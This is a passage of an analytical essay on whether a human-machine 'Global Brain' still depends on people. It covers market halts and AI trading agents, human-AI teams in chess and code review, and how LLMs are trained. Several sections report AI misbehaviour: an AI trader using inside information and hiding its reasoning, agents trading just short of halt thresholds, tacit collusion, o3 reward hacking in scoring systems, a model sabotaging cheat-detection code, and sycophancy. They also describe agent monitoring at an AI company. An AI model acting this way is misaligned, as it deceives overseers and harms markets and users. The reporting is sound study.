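On 7 July the sidecar took effect at 10:23 a.m., but the index kept falling and triggered the circuit breaker at 1:51 p.m. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) counts this as the sixth such halt of the year and the twelfth ever, so 2026 had already matched all earlier years combined. On 15 October the index closed down 7.6 per cent despite a halt. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) reports that on 6 November the index was down 8.5 per cent when trading stopped at 9:03 a.m. It fell as much as 8.7 per cent that day and closed down 6 per cent, according to IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. The halt may have helped the index recover some of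 its loss, but the government also held an emergency meeting that day.

The November fall had a cause that people could understand, because investors feared that spending on AI data centres would slow. A pause gives people time to think, but they may still decide to sell. The five-second pause in 2010 worked so well because much of the fall came from how the programs were trading, not from news. Price limits are also temporary. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) reports that Nasdaq-100 futures hit a 7 per cent upper limit on 23 November after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive. The stock market opened about ten minutes later, and the Nasdaq Composite index rose 7.7 per cent that day.

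A halt also has limited reach. UA.News points out that funds holding Korean shares can keep trading in the United States while the Seoul market is closed. A worldwide network would need an authority that could stop all its important parts at once, or activity would move to the parts still running.

### AI agents that could avoid a halt

Most of the programs in the 2010 crash followed fairly narrow instructions. AI agents may have much more freedom to choose their methods, though few firms yet let them trade by themselves. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, in The Brussels Times, describes a speech in which European Central Bank (ECB) president Christine Lagarde said that 5 per cent of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

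Regulators worry that many agents will do the same thing at once. Constantin's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports that deputy governor Sarah Breeden gave this warning in June 2026, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the same risk in November. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr is concerned about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. Johnson's model supports this concern because it predicts large swings when many traders use few strategies. Even slow and sophisticated agents could crowd into the same trades if they all ran on the same model.

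Arab48's *القرار للوكلاء* (2026) describes an ECB simulation in which two kinds of agents acted as investors who could withdraw their money from a fund. Under some conditions, all the agents that learned by trial and error withdrew even though the economic fundamentals were strong. Agents based on large language models were less likely to do this, but their decisions became more varied and harder to predict when conditions were middling. That variety might prevent mass withdrawals, but it would also make the agents harder to supervise.

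Agents may also learn to cooperate against other investors. Arab48 describes a 2025 paper in which simulated traders that learned by trial and error kept their profits above the competitive level, even though they didn't communicate and nobody intended them to collude. Competition law mainly targets agreements between people, so it may miss this. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has a similar concern about collusion.

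So far, people have kept control of markets without taking part in each trade. They own the firms, write the rules, and can halt trading or cancel trades afterwards. This control rests on legal authority outside the market, which no firm can overcome by trading faster. But if machines also ran the regulators and courts, that authority would no longer be independent of them.

It also helped that the programs had no goal that a halt could frustrate. The mutual fund's algorithm carried on selling after the five-second pause. An AI agent that sought the highest profit over a year might learn where the thresholds were and trade just short of them, or move to a market that stayed open. In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee warned that models might learn that market stress was profitable and act to make it more likely. Lagarde cited an experiment in which an AI model acting as a trader used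 inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. Such an agent could obey every halt and still hide the information people needed to call one in time.

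## People and machines working together in chess, experiments and software

In electronic markets, people can still halt the trading that machines carry out, but that power alone is not enough to support the dependence claim. A network will keep needing people as working parts only if they still improve its results after machines become better at the work. Chess has the longest record of this kind of teamwork, because computers overtook the best players about twenty years ago and some tournaments let people and computers play as a team.

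### Amateurs with computers

In "freestyle" chess, players may get help from anyone or anything. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* lists computers, books, club mates and grandmasters as permitted help at a 2005 event. Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines at the time, failed to reach the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), published before the final, tentatively concluded that the strongest player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

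Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, then won the tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and defeated teams of strong grandmasters. Their ratings were 1685 and about 1400, while a grandmaster's is usually around 2500 or higher. Under the rating formula, a player rated 1685 would score about one point in a hundred games against one rated 2500.

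The former world champion Garry Kasparov thought the amateurs won because they were good at directing their computers. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method. This was encouraging for anyone who hoped people would remain useful, since many people could learn the skill that mattered.

Seven more tournaments had been held by 2008, and the machines did better in some of them. A team running Hydra's hardware won the second. In the sixth, Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, a program called Rybka on 32 processors did better than the human-led teams in the qualifying round. But teams of people and computers took the top four places in the final. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel credits much of their success to their openings, so people were still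 contributing ideas that a fast processor did not find during the game.

A harder test is to give a person an older program and set the pair against a newer one. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky asks whether a grandmaster can make up the difference between two such programs. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played two games against the newer program, Stockfish, with help from an old version of Rybka. He drew one and lost the other. Two games prove little, but they suggest that a few years of progress in software already added more strength than an elite player's advice.

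### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and their world championship allows chess programs, so it has continued the experiment of pairing people with machines for much longer. Before computers mattered, the best player could dominate the championship. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a veteran player, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that players drew 75 per cent of the games in the 25th final and 93 per cent in the 30th.

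The share of drawn games fell to 87.5 per cent in the 32nd final, played from 2020 to 2022, but one player was responsible for most of the drop. According to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a forum post, he lost 13 of the 17 games that weren't drawn. The other 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games with each other, or 97 per cent. Jon Edwards of the United States became champion on a tie-break after two wins and 14 draws.

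In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) denies that he simply had the best computers. He says his new opening moves and long-term plans were human ideas that he checked by computer. In one game he spent 38 moves forcing his opponent to advance a single pawn by one square, a plan he believes no computer would find. He had to force the advance before reaching the limit of fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have ended the game. The plan worked, but the game was still a draw.

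His account is plausible, but nobody played the same tournament with his computers and without him. The other finalists' contributions evidently made little difference to their results. In November 2023, when the next final had produced 55 draws, a commenter in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) said he would not be surprised if the only win came from a player miscopying the computer's move.

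The draws may exaggerate how little people add, because there is probably a limit to how well chess can be played. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a game should end in a draw if both sides play properly. If he was right, no idea can beat an opponent whose computer makes no mistakes. Science and engineering have no such limit, so people's ideas might remain valuable there for longer. Chess also has a fixed goal, so people can't contribute by choosing one, which is among the main things they could do in other fields.

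### When a person should overrule the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same effect across many kinds of work in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people performed alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They calculated differences in a standard way, dividing the gap between two average scores by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

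| Combination compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI usually helped people, but that on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better together in tasks such as writing or making images, though this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They did worse in tasks where people chose among set options, and the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with a routine part that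 a machine can do.

The last two rows matter most for the dependence claim. In one set of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. When people identified birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

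In more than 95 per cent of the combinations studied, a person made the final decision. In a yes-or-no task, that person improves on the machine only if they are right more than half the times they overrule it. For example, if people overruled the AI on 20 of 100 hotel reviews and were right about 8, they would correct 8 mistakes and introduce 12. The score would fall from 73 to 69, as it did in the experiment.

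As a machine improves, it becomes harder for a person to add to its accuracy by checking its answers, even if the person gets no worse at checking. Suppose a checker corrects 90 per cent of a machine's mistakes but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, the checker corrects about 24 mistakes in every 100 cases and adds about 4. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the checker corrects about 1 and adds about 5. The checker starts to do more harm than good when the machine's accuracy passes about 95 per cent.

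However, this assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the checker remains worthwhile until the machine is right about 99.94 per cent of the time. People may therefore be most useful for catching rare and dangerous errors, but they may struggle to recognize these errors if the machine knows the subject much better than they do.

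Vaccaro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from two common remedies, having the AI explain its suggestions and having it state how confident it was. They think it would be better to divide the work in advance so that each partner does what it does best, but only three of the experiments tried this. Their sample leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where cooperation might matter most, and it predates most current AI systems.

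### Who reads the code

In a 2025 METR study, 16 experienced open-source developers did tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date.

A later study followed a software company into 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

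The company reached the goal after ten months. He and his colleagues attribute an increase of about 46 per cent to AI in their preferred estimate, but developers chose when to start using it, so the exact effect is uncertain. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the company sent much of the reviewing to AI.

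| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before. People reviewed more than twice as many, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, so people saw a smaller share of what the company produced. Their reviews also became less detailed on average, because most of the additional ones were approvals without comment.

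This did not visibly harm the code. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps human review had been adding little, or AI reviewers had become good enough at it. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, so damage could build up unseen. They also consider the company unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on what its developers could spend on the tools.

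Open-source projects show a similar decline in scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers who did not own the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members did. AI-written code can also take people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

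### Work inside the AI companies

The most recent evidence is self-reported by the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, it had used less agent time than human labour. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can run for hours without achieving anything.

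OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often its researchers' agents succeeded. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If those interventions were necessary, this is good evidence that people still added something. According to OpenAI, people also set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Planning made up very little of the text the agents produced, but this is weak evidence that the agents had little influence on plans, because a one-sentence decision can lead to thousands of lines of code.

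Anthropic's figures suggest a similar division of labour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, and led 26 per cent. AI did not work entirely without people in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods.

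About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitoring program checked each action before it happened. Each week, another program flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two records per thousand, so there must have been 50 to 100 million records a week, and this system showed people about one in every one to two million.

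People could hardly read all those records, so it is sensible to have the program choose the worst ones, but the reviewers then have to trust its choice.

An experiment that Anthropic describes shows how much research people can leave to AI agents. The question was whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Agents closed 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so a high score did not quite mean the agents had achieved what people wanted.

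### Goals, rare cases and responsibility

This experiment suggests why people remain more important in research than in chess. The rules of chess define winning, but in research somebody has to decide which problem matters and whether a high score means it has been solved. People's advantage in making these decisions may shrink as models get better at choosing what to do next, though their right to set the goals does not depend on that advantage.

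People may also help with rare cases, as Edwards did when he saw a plan that he thought his computer would miss. But they need practice to become skilled at handling such cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the hardest situations while taking away the routine work they learned from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at finding errors, and were not significantly faster on average.

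The decline may already affect people who build AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They found that output had grown in leading open-source AI projects while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They argue that AI may produce too much work for people to oversee long before any single piece becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

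In chess, people seem to have clearly improved on the machine for a decade or two. In software, that period may be shorter. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in little more than a year, and AI review became more common than human review soon after the company set its target. People moved from writing code to reviewing it, and are now moving to supervising the AI reviewers. Nobody knows whether AI will also take over choosing goals.

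Bodkin and colleagues propose a reason to keep people involved even if they do not improve the work. Independent auditors would pick out important pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI's help, as in an oral examination. If nobody on the team understood a piece well enough, the team would have to stop developing it, and hold back any release that depended on it, until somebody did. Auditing only a sample would keep the cost down, but teams would still have to prepare to explain any piece, which would slow them down. A company would therefore be reluctant to adopt strict audits unless its rivals had to do the same.

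## Large language models as a distillation of human knowledge

Even when people no longer check a machine's work, they may have contributed to it years earlier by writing the text it learned from. Heylighen discounted IBM's Watson for this reason in 2012. Watson had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions the year before, using about 200 million stored pages and no Internet connection, but Heylighen argued that its knowledge was "not 'artificial'" because millions of people had written it.

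Large language models have learned from far more text than Watson stored, and they write software and run experiments as well as answer questions. If these models are distillations of what humanity has written, the most capable AI systems are in a sense products of the Global Brain, and their progress partly supports the emergence claim. But the remark about Watson concerns only the source of its knowledge. A doctor learned nearly everything she knows from other people, yet she can treat patients after her teachers have died and use her knowledge in ways they would have hated.

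### Three steps of training

Developers usually make a language model in three steps, and each step takes less from people than the one before.

The model starts as a vast set of adjustable numbers with no knowledge. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the token that the author actually wrote more probable. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 50 per cent, the penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, or 1 bit. Raising the probability to 80 per cent cuts the penalty to 0.32 bits. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Predicting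 text well takes knowledge of people as well as of facts. For example, knowing what each heir wants helps in predicting the next line of a quarrel over a will.

The second step teaches the model which of the many things people might write they would like to read. People compare two answers to the same request, and a separate model learns to give answers scores that predict these choices. If the answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

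1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the probabilities it learned in the first step. Far fewer people take part in this stage than wrote the text used in the first. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors, who followed the company's guidelines. Raters nevertheless preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large.

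In the third step, developers set problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this training raised the score of an early version of its R1 model from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent on problems from an American mathematics competition. People had supplied the problems, the answers and the text the model first learned from, but in this step nobody showed it how to reach a solution.

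### A tool of the collective or a copy of it

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Like prices in Hayek's account, a large model condenses what many people know and loses much of the detail. It also lets people rework the text it learned from, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. In *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi add that anyone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an answer back to particular authors. Shalizi (2025) considers such models more like a new form of information retrieval than like minds.

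Jason Burton, who led a 2024 article by 28 researchers on language models and collective intelligence, said in an interview that querying a model is "a kind of distilled form of crowdsourcing". The model's answer resembles what many people have said in reply to similar questions, and the second step of training adds the preferences of many more. *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the article, describes language models as both products and tools of collective intelligence. *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (Vasilaki, 2025) similarly treats them as collective human knowledge that a conversation brings to life.

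Large language models support the Global Brain school's case if they are a better tool that the collective has made for itself. A villager with a phone can draw on much of what humanity knows about wells or fevers, which is close to the omniscience that Heylighen promised in "Return to Eden?". The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that many people are becoming nodes of a global brain.

But Farrell and colleagues go further, saying that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger will not change this. Their description best fits the first step of training. A model trained on task success tries a second approach when the first one fails, unlike a library catalogue. Something can also be both a social technology and an agent. Farrell and colleagues class bureaucracies as social technologies, and by List and Pettit's account an organization can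 be an agent with judgments of its own.

A market also differs from a language model in that it produces new prices only while people keep buying and selling. On this reading, people have copied the collective into a system that can run without it. If everybody stopped writing, a model would still answer questions and write programs for as long as its computers ran, though its knowledge of the world would slowly go out of date.

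One proposal is meant to keep the tool from becoming such a copy. *LLM-Assisted Iterative Evolution with Swarm Intelligence Toward SuperBrain* (Weigang, Brom and Siefert, 2025) proposes a collective intelligence built from pairs, each made up of a person and a model that has adapted to that person over many conversations. The pairs exchange their best methods, and a higher-level system combines those methods. Weigang and colleagues offer this as a decentralized alternative to AI systems that improve by rewriting their own code. They plan to try it on scheduling take-offs for small aircraft in Brasília, where people would tune an algorithm for different conditions and the model would then learn from their solutions.

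The model is supposed to absorb each user's knowledge, strategies and style of reasoning, but the better it does so, the less the user has left to contribute. If it did so perfectly, the user could add only new experience. Weigang and colleagues also restrict human contributions to "high-value" users such as scientists, lawyers and managers. A collective intelligence that learned only from this minority would represent humanity less well than an ordinary chatbot does.

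### Knowing what people value

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values together with human knowledge. In 2012 he thought that an isolated AI would lack values because programmers could not write them in. He still thinks programmers can't do this, but he now believes they don't have to, because the text that models learn from already contains those values.

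His example is a model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is". Most writers respect ordinary morality, so continuations such as "morally wrong" are likely and "a type of motor sport" is practically impossible. The model produces the decent answer because it is probable, without using a separate list of values.

Heylighen points out that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms, far too many for any machine to evaluate one by one. Every real intelligence therefore has to ignore nearly all its options, and he thinks values pick out the few worth considering. He concludes that intelligence and values can't vary independently in a language model, contrary to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He also rejects Bostrom's prediction that AIs with different goals would all seek power, because he thinks no system could work out which steps best serve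 an all-purpose goal.

This argument shows that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore most of its options, but not that the way must be human. Heylighen also illustrates the problem with chess, which has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, with winning as its only value. It searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as the leading conventional program and still beat it, because it had learned which moves were worth examining. Seeking power doesn't take an impossible calculation either. A system can use the rule of thumb that money and influence help with almost anything, which takes little computation and is common in human writing.

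The example about killing also depends on its context. If a warlord in a novel says the same words, the probable continuation is what the warlord would say next. People have written sermons and charters of rights, but also propaganda, confessions and instructions for fraud, and a model that predicts all of them must have learned the values of both good and bad people. The first step of training therefore gives a model broad knowledge of human values without making any of them its own. The prompt and the later training steps determine which values guide its answers.

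Heylighen partly allows for this by saying that AI systems have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". A living thing has something at stake because it must constantly rebuild itself or die. A model, he argues, will do nothing to restore its electricity supply, and users select it for pleasing them. He also warns that a model that agrees with everyone may confirm a troubled person's delusions. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The model had learned what people approve of in the moment, which is a human preference but often a poor guide to what is good for them.

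### What training for success changes

The third step raises more doubt about the value claim, since a program that checks answers rewards anything that passes the check. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model, asked to write a fast program, searched the scoring system for the answer that system had already computed and returned it. o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks. When METR later asked it whether such a solution fitted the task designers' intentions, it answered no all ten times.

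o3 could state what people wanted but did something else, which is a very clear example of knowledge being separate from goals. It may have learned to separate them because success in training depended on the score rather than on what the designers meant, but METR could not confirm this because it did not observe o3's training.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic followed a model through training. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating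 was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think the model had probably already learned to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Characters who cheat in stories often lie too. Training that led the model to cheat therefore also led it to behave badly in other ways, unless the instructions made cheating acceptable. Heylighen is right, then, that a language model's knowledge and values are connected. But this connection can spread bad values as easily as good ones, and a small fault in the scoring may be enough to spread the bad ones.

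Researchers still dispute how far the third step takes a model from human text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) let models make many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, models trained only through the first step solved as many problems as the further-trained versions, or more. This suggests that success training mostly helps a model reach sooner the solutions it could already find, so that even its reasoning is largely a distillation of what people wrote. *ProRL*, a reply from a team at Nvidia the same year, reports that longer training on more varied tasks does produce solutions that the original model never finds. Both results may be right, since they concern different amounts of training, and companies have strong reasons to train for longer.

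Keeping to human language also seems to hinder models' reasoning. The early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. DeepSeek then rewarded its successor for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly lowered its performance. ByteDance's DAPO training method dropped the penalty for straying from the original model, because a model has to change a lot to learn to reason at length. This loosened the model's tie to human text. Neither change made a model hostile to people, but developers who want to keep such ties may have to accept weaker performance than their rivals.

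Learning from human text gives a model extensive knowledge of human goals and a tendency to act on some of them, as anyone can confirm by asking a chatbot for advice. This tendency lasts only if later training supports it, which depends on the company that designs the training. This is Friendly AI's old problem of preserving good values as a system changes, but developers can now at least study it.

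### Fewer questions and fewer readers

Language models, like search engines, draw on what people keep writing, but they may also lead people to write less. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*, another summary of Burton's article, warns that the models could weaken people's motivation to contribute to shared resources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions.

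In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) measured how ChatGPT affected activity on Stack Overflow. Because activity had already been declining for years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they compared the site with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was not yet much help. Within six months of the release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these sites. Both beginners and experienced users posted less, and the quality of posts, as rated by other users, did not rise, so ChatGPT was replacing more than dull and repetitive questions. By December 2025 the site received about 4,000 new questions a month, compared with around 200,000 at its peak.

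Wikipedia has lost less. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human page views were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. The fall became visible only after the foundation improved its detection of bots posing as human readers. The foundation attributed the decline partly to search engines that answer questions on the results page, often with text from Wikipedia. Fewer visits probably mean fewer new volunteers and donors, but a fall in reading does not show that editing has declined, and an encyclopaedia can survive for a long time on its existing editors.

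The decline of Stack Overflow is weaker evidence for the dependence claim than it looks. Models learned to program partly from the site's answers, but programming is also the field in which they need such answers least. When a new software library appears, a model can read the documentation, write some code, run it and learn from what fails, much as a human expert would before posting an answer. People remain harder to replace as a source on things no program can check, such as what happened at a town council meeting or how a new medicine makes patients feel.

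Programmers still ask these questions, but now they ask chatbots. When they correct a wrong answer, the company that runs the chatbot may learn from it. Knowledge that used to accumulate on a public site would then accumulate inside that company, where neither rival companies nor other programmers can read it. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar, old conflict between people who produce information and those who distribute it. Each side needs the other, but profits by paying it as little as possible.

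Producers have some bargaining power in this conflict, but they discovered it late. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others were paying for large-scale access to its content. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books, but the judge in the case had already ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was lawful. A writer who stops publishing can withhold only future work, because existing models retain what they learned from earlier work.

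### Models trained on the output of models

Some researchers expected language models to need fresh human writing for a more basic reason. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. After several generations, a model given a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. They called this degradation "model collapse".

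When language models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and each model learns from 1,000 documents generated by the previous model, which uses the word at the same rate. The chance that none of those documents contains the word is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Once the word is gone, no later model can recover it. Common words last much longer, so the text grows blander well before it stops making sense.

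Critics objected that nobody trains models like this, because developers don't throw away the human text they already have. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined the difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* In a simple statistical model, if each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after one. If the output is added to the existing data, the error grows only by the factor

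1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations the error is therefore 100 times as large in the first case but only about 1.6 times in the second. Experiments with small language models gave similar results. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data made the damage much smaller.

Developers now deliberately use models to generate training text. About 40 per cent of the text in the first stage of training Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic, according to its technical report (2024). Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. This shows that a model can surpass the one it learned from. However, many of the synthetic passages were based on human ones, and the developers filtered them carefully, so the result is weak evidence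 about the effects of carelessly copying text from the web.

Model collapse is thus weak support for the dependence claim, because an archive of old human writing is enough to prevent the worst of it, even if people write nothing new. But the archive would go out of date. A machine that had only writing from 2026 or earlier would have no information about the tastes, quarrels and discoveries of 2030. It would have to get that information from people or gather it with cameras, instruments and experiments, though it would need less of it if its goals had less to do with people.

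### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler loss, that of variety. The paper presents 26,000 requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. When 25 models answered that request 50 times each, nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. On a larger set of such requests, answers from different models were on average between 71 and 82 per cent similar by a numerical measure of meaning. The models came from competing companies, but they had learned from much the same web pages and, in many cases, from each other's output. The second step of training probably adds to the sameness, because it rewards answers that most raters like.

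Heylighen wrote in 2000 that a Global Brain would be no smarter than one person if everybody chose alike. Statistics gives this a precise form. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, each with the same typical error, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. Their average is as accurate as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

people whose errors are independent. A thousand people with no correlation count as a thousand. If the correlation is 0.1, they count as about ten, and if it is 0.5, as about two. Adding more people hardly helps, since the number can never exceed 1/*r*. Eight billion people with a correlation of 0.1 would still count as only ten.

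In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models make the same mistakes, which similar metaphors alone do not prove. In one large set of results, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

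Minorities stand to lose most when language models distill human knowledge. *AI as social technology* explains that a statistical model trained to do well on average trades accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones, and so serves small groups worse. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development adds that if a model leaves out minority views, its users may believe in a consensus that doesn't exist.

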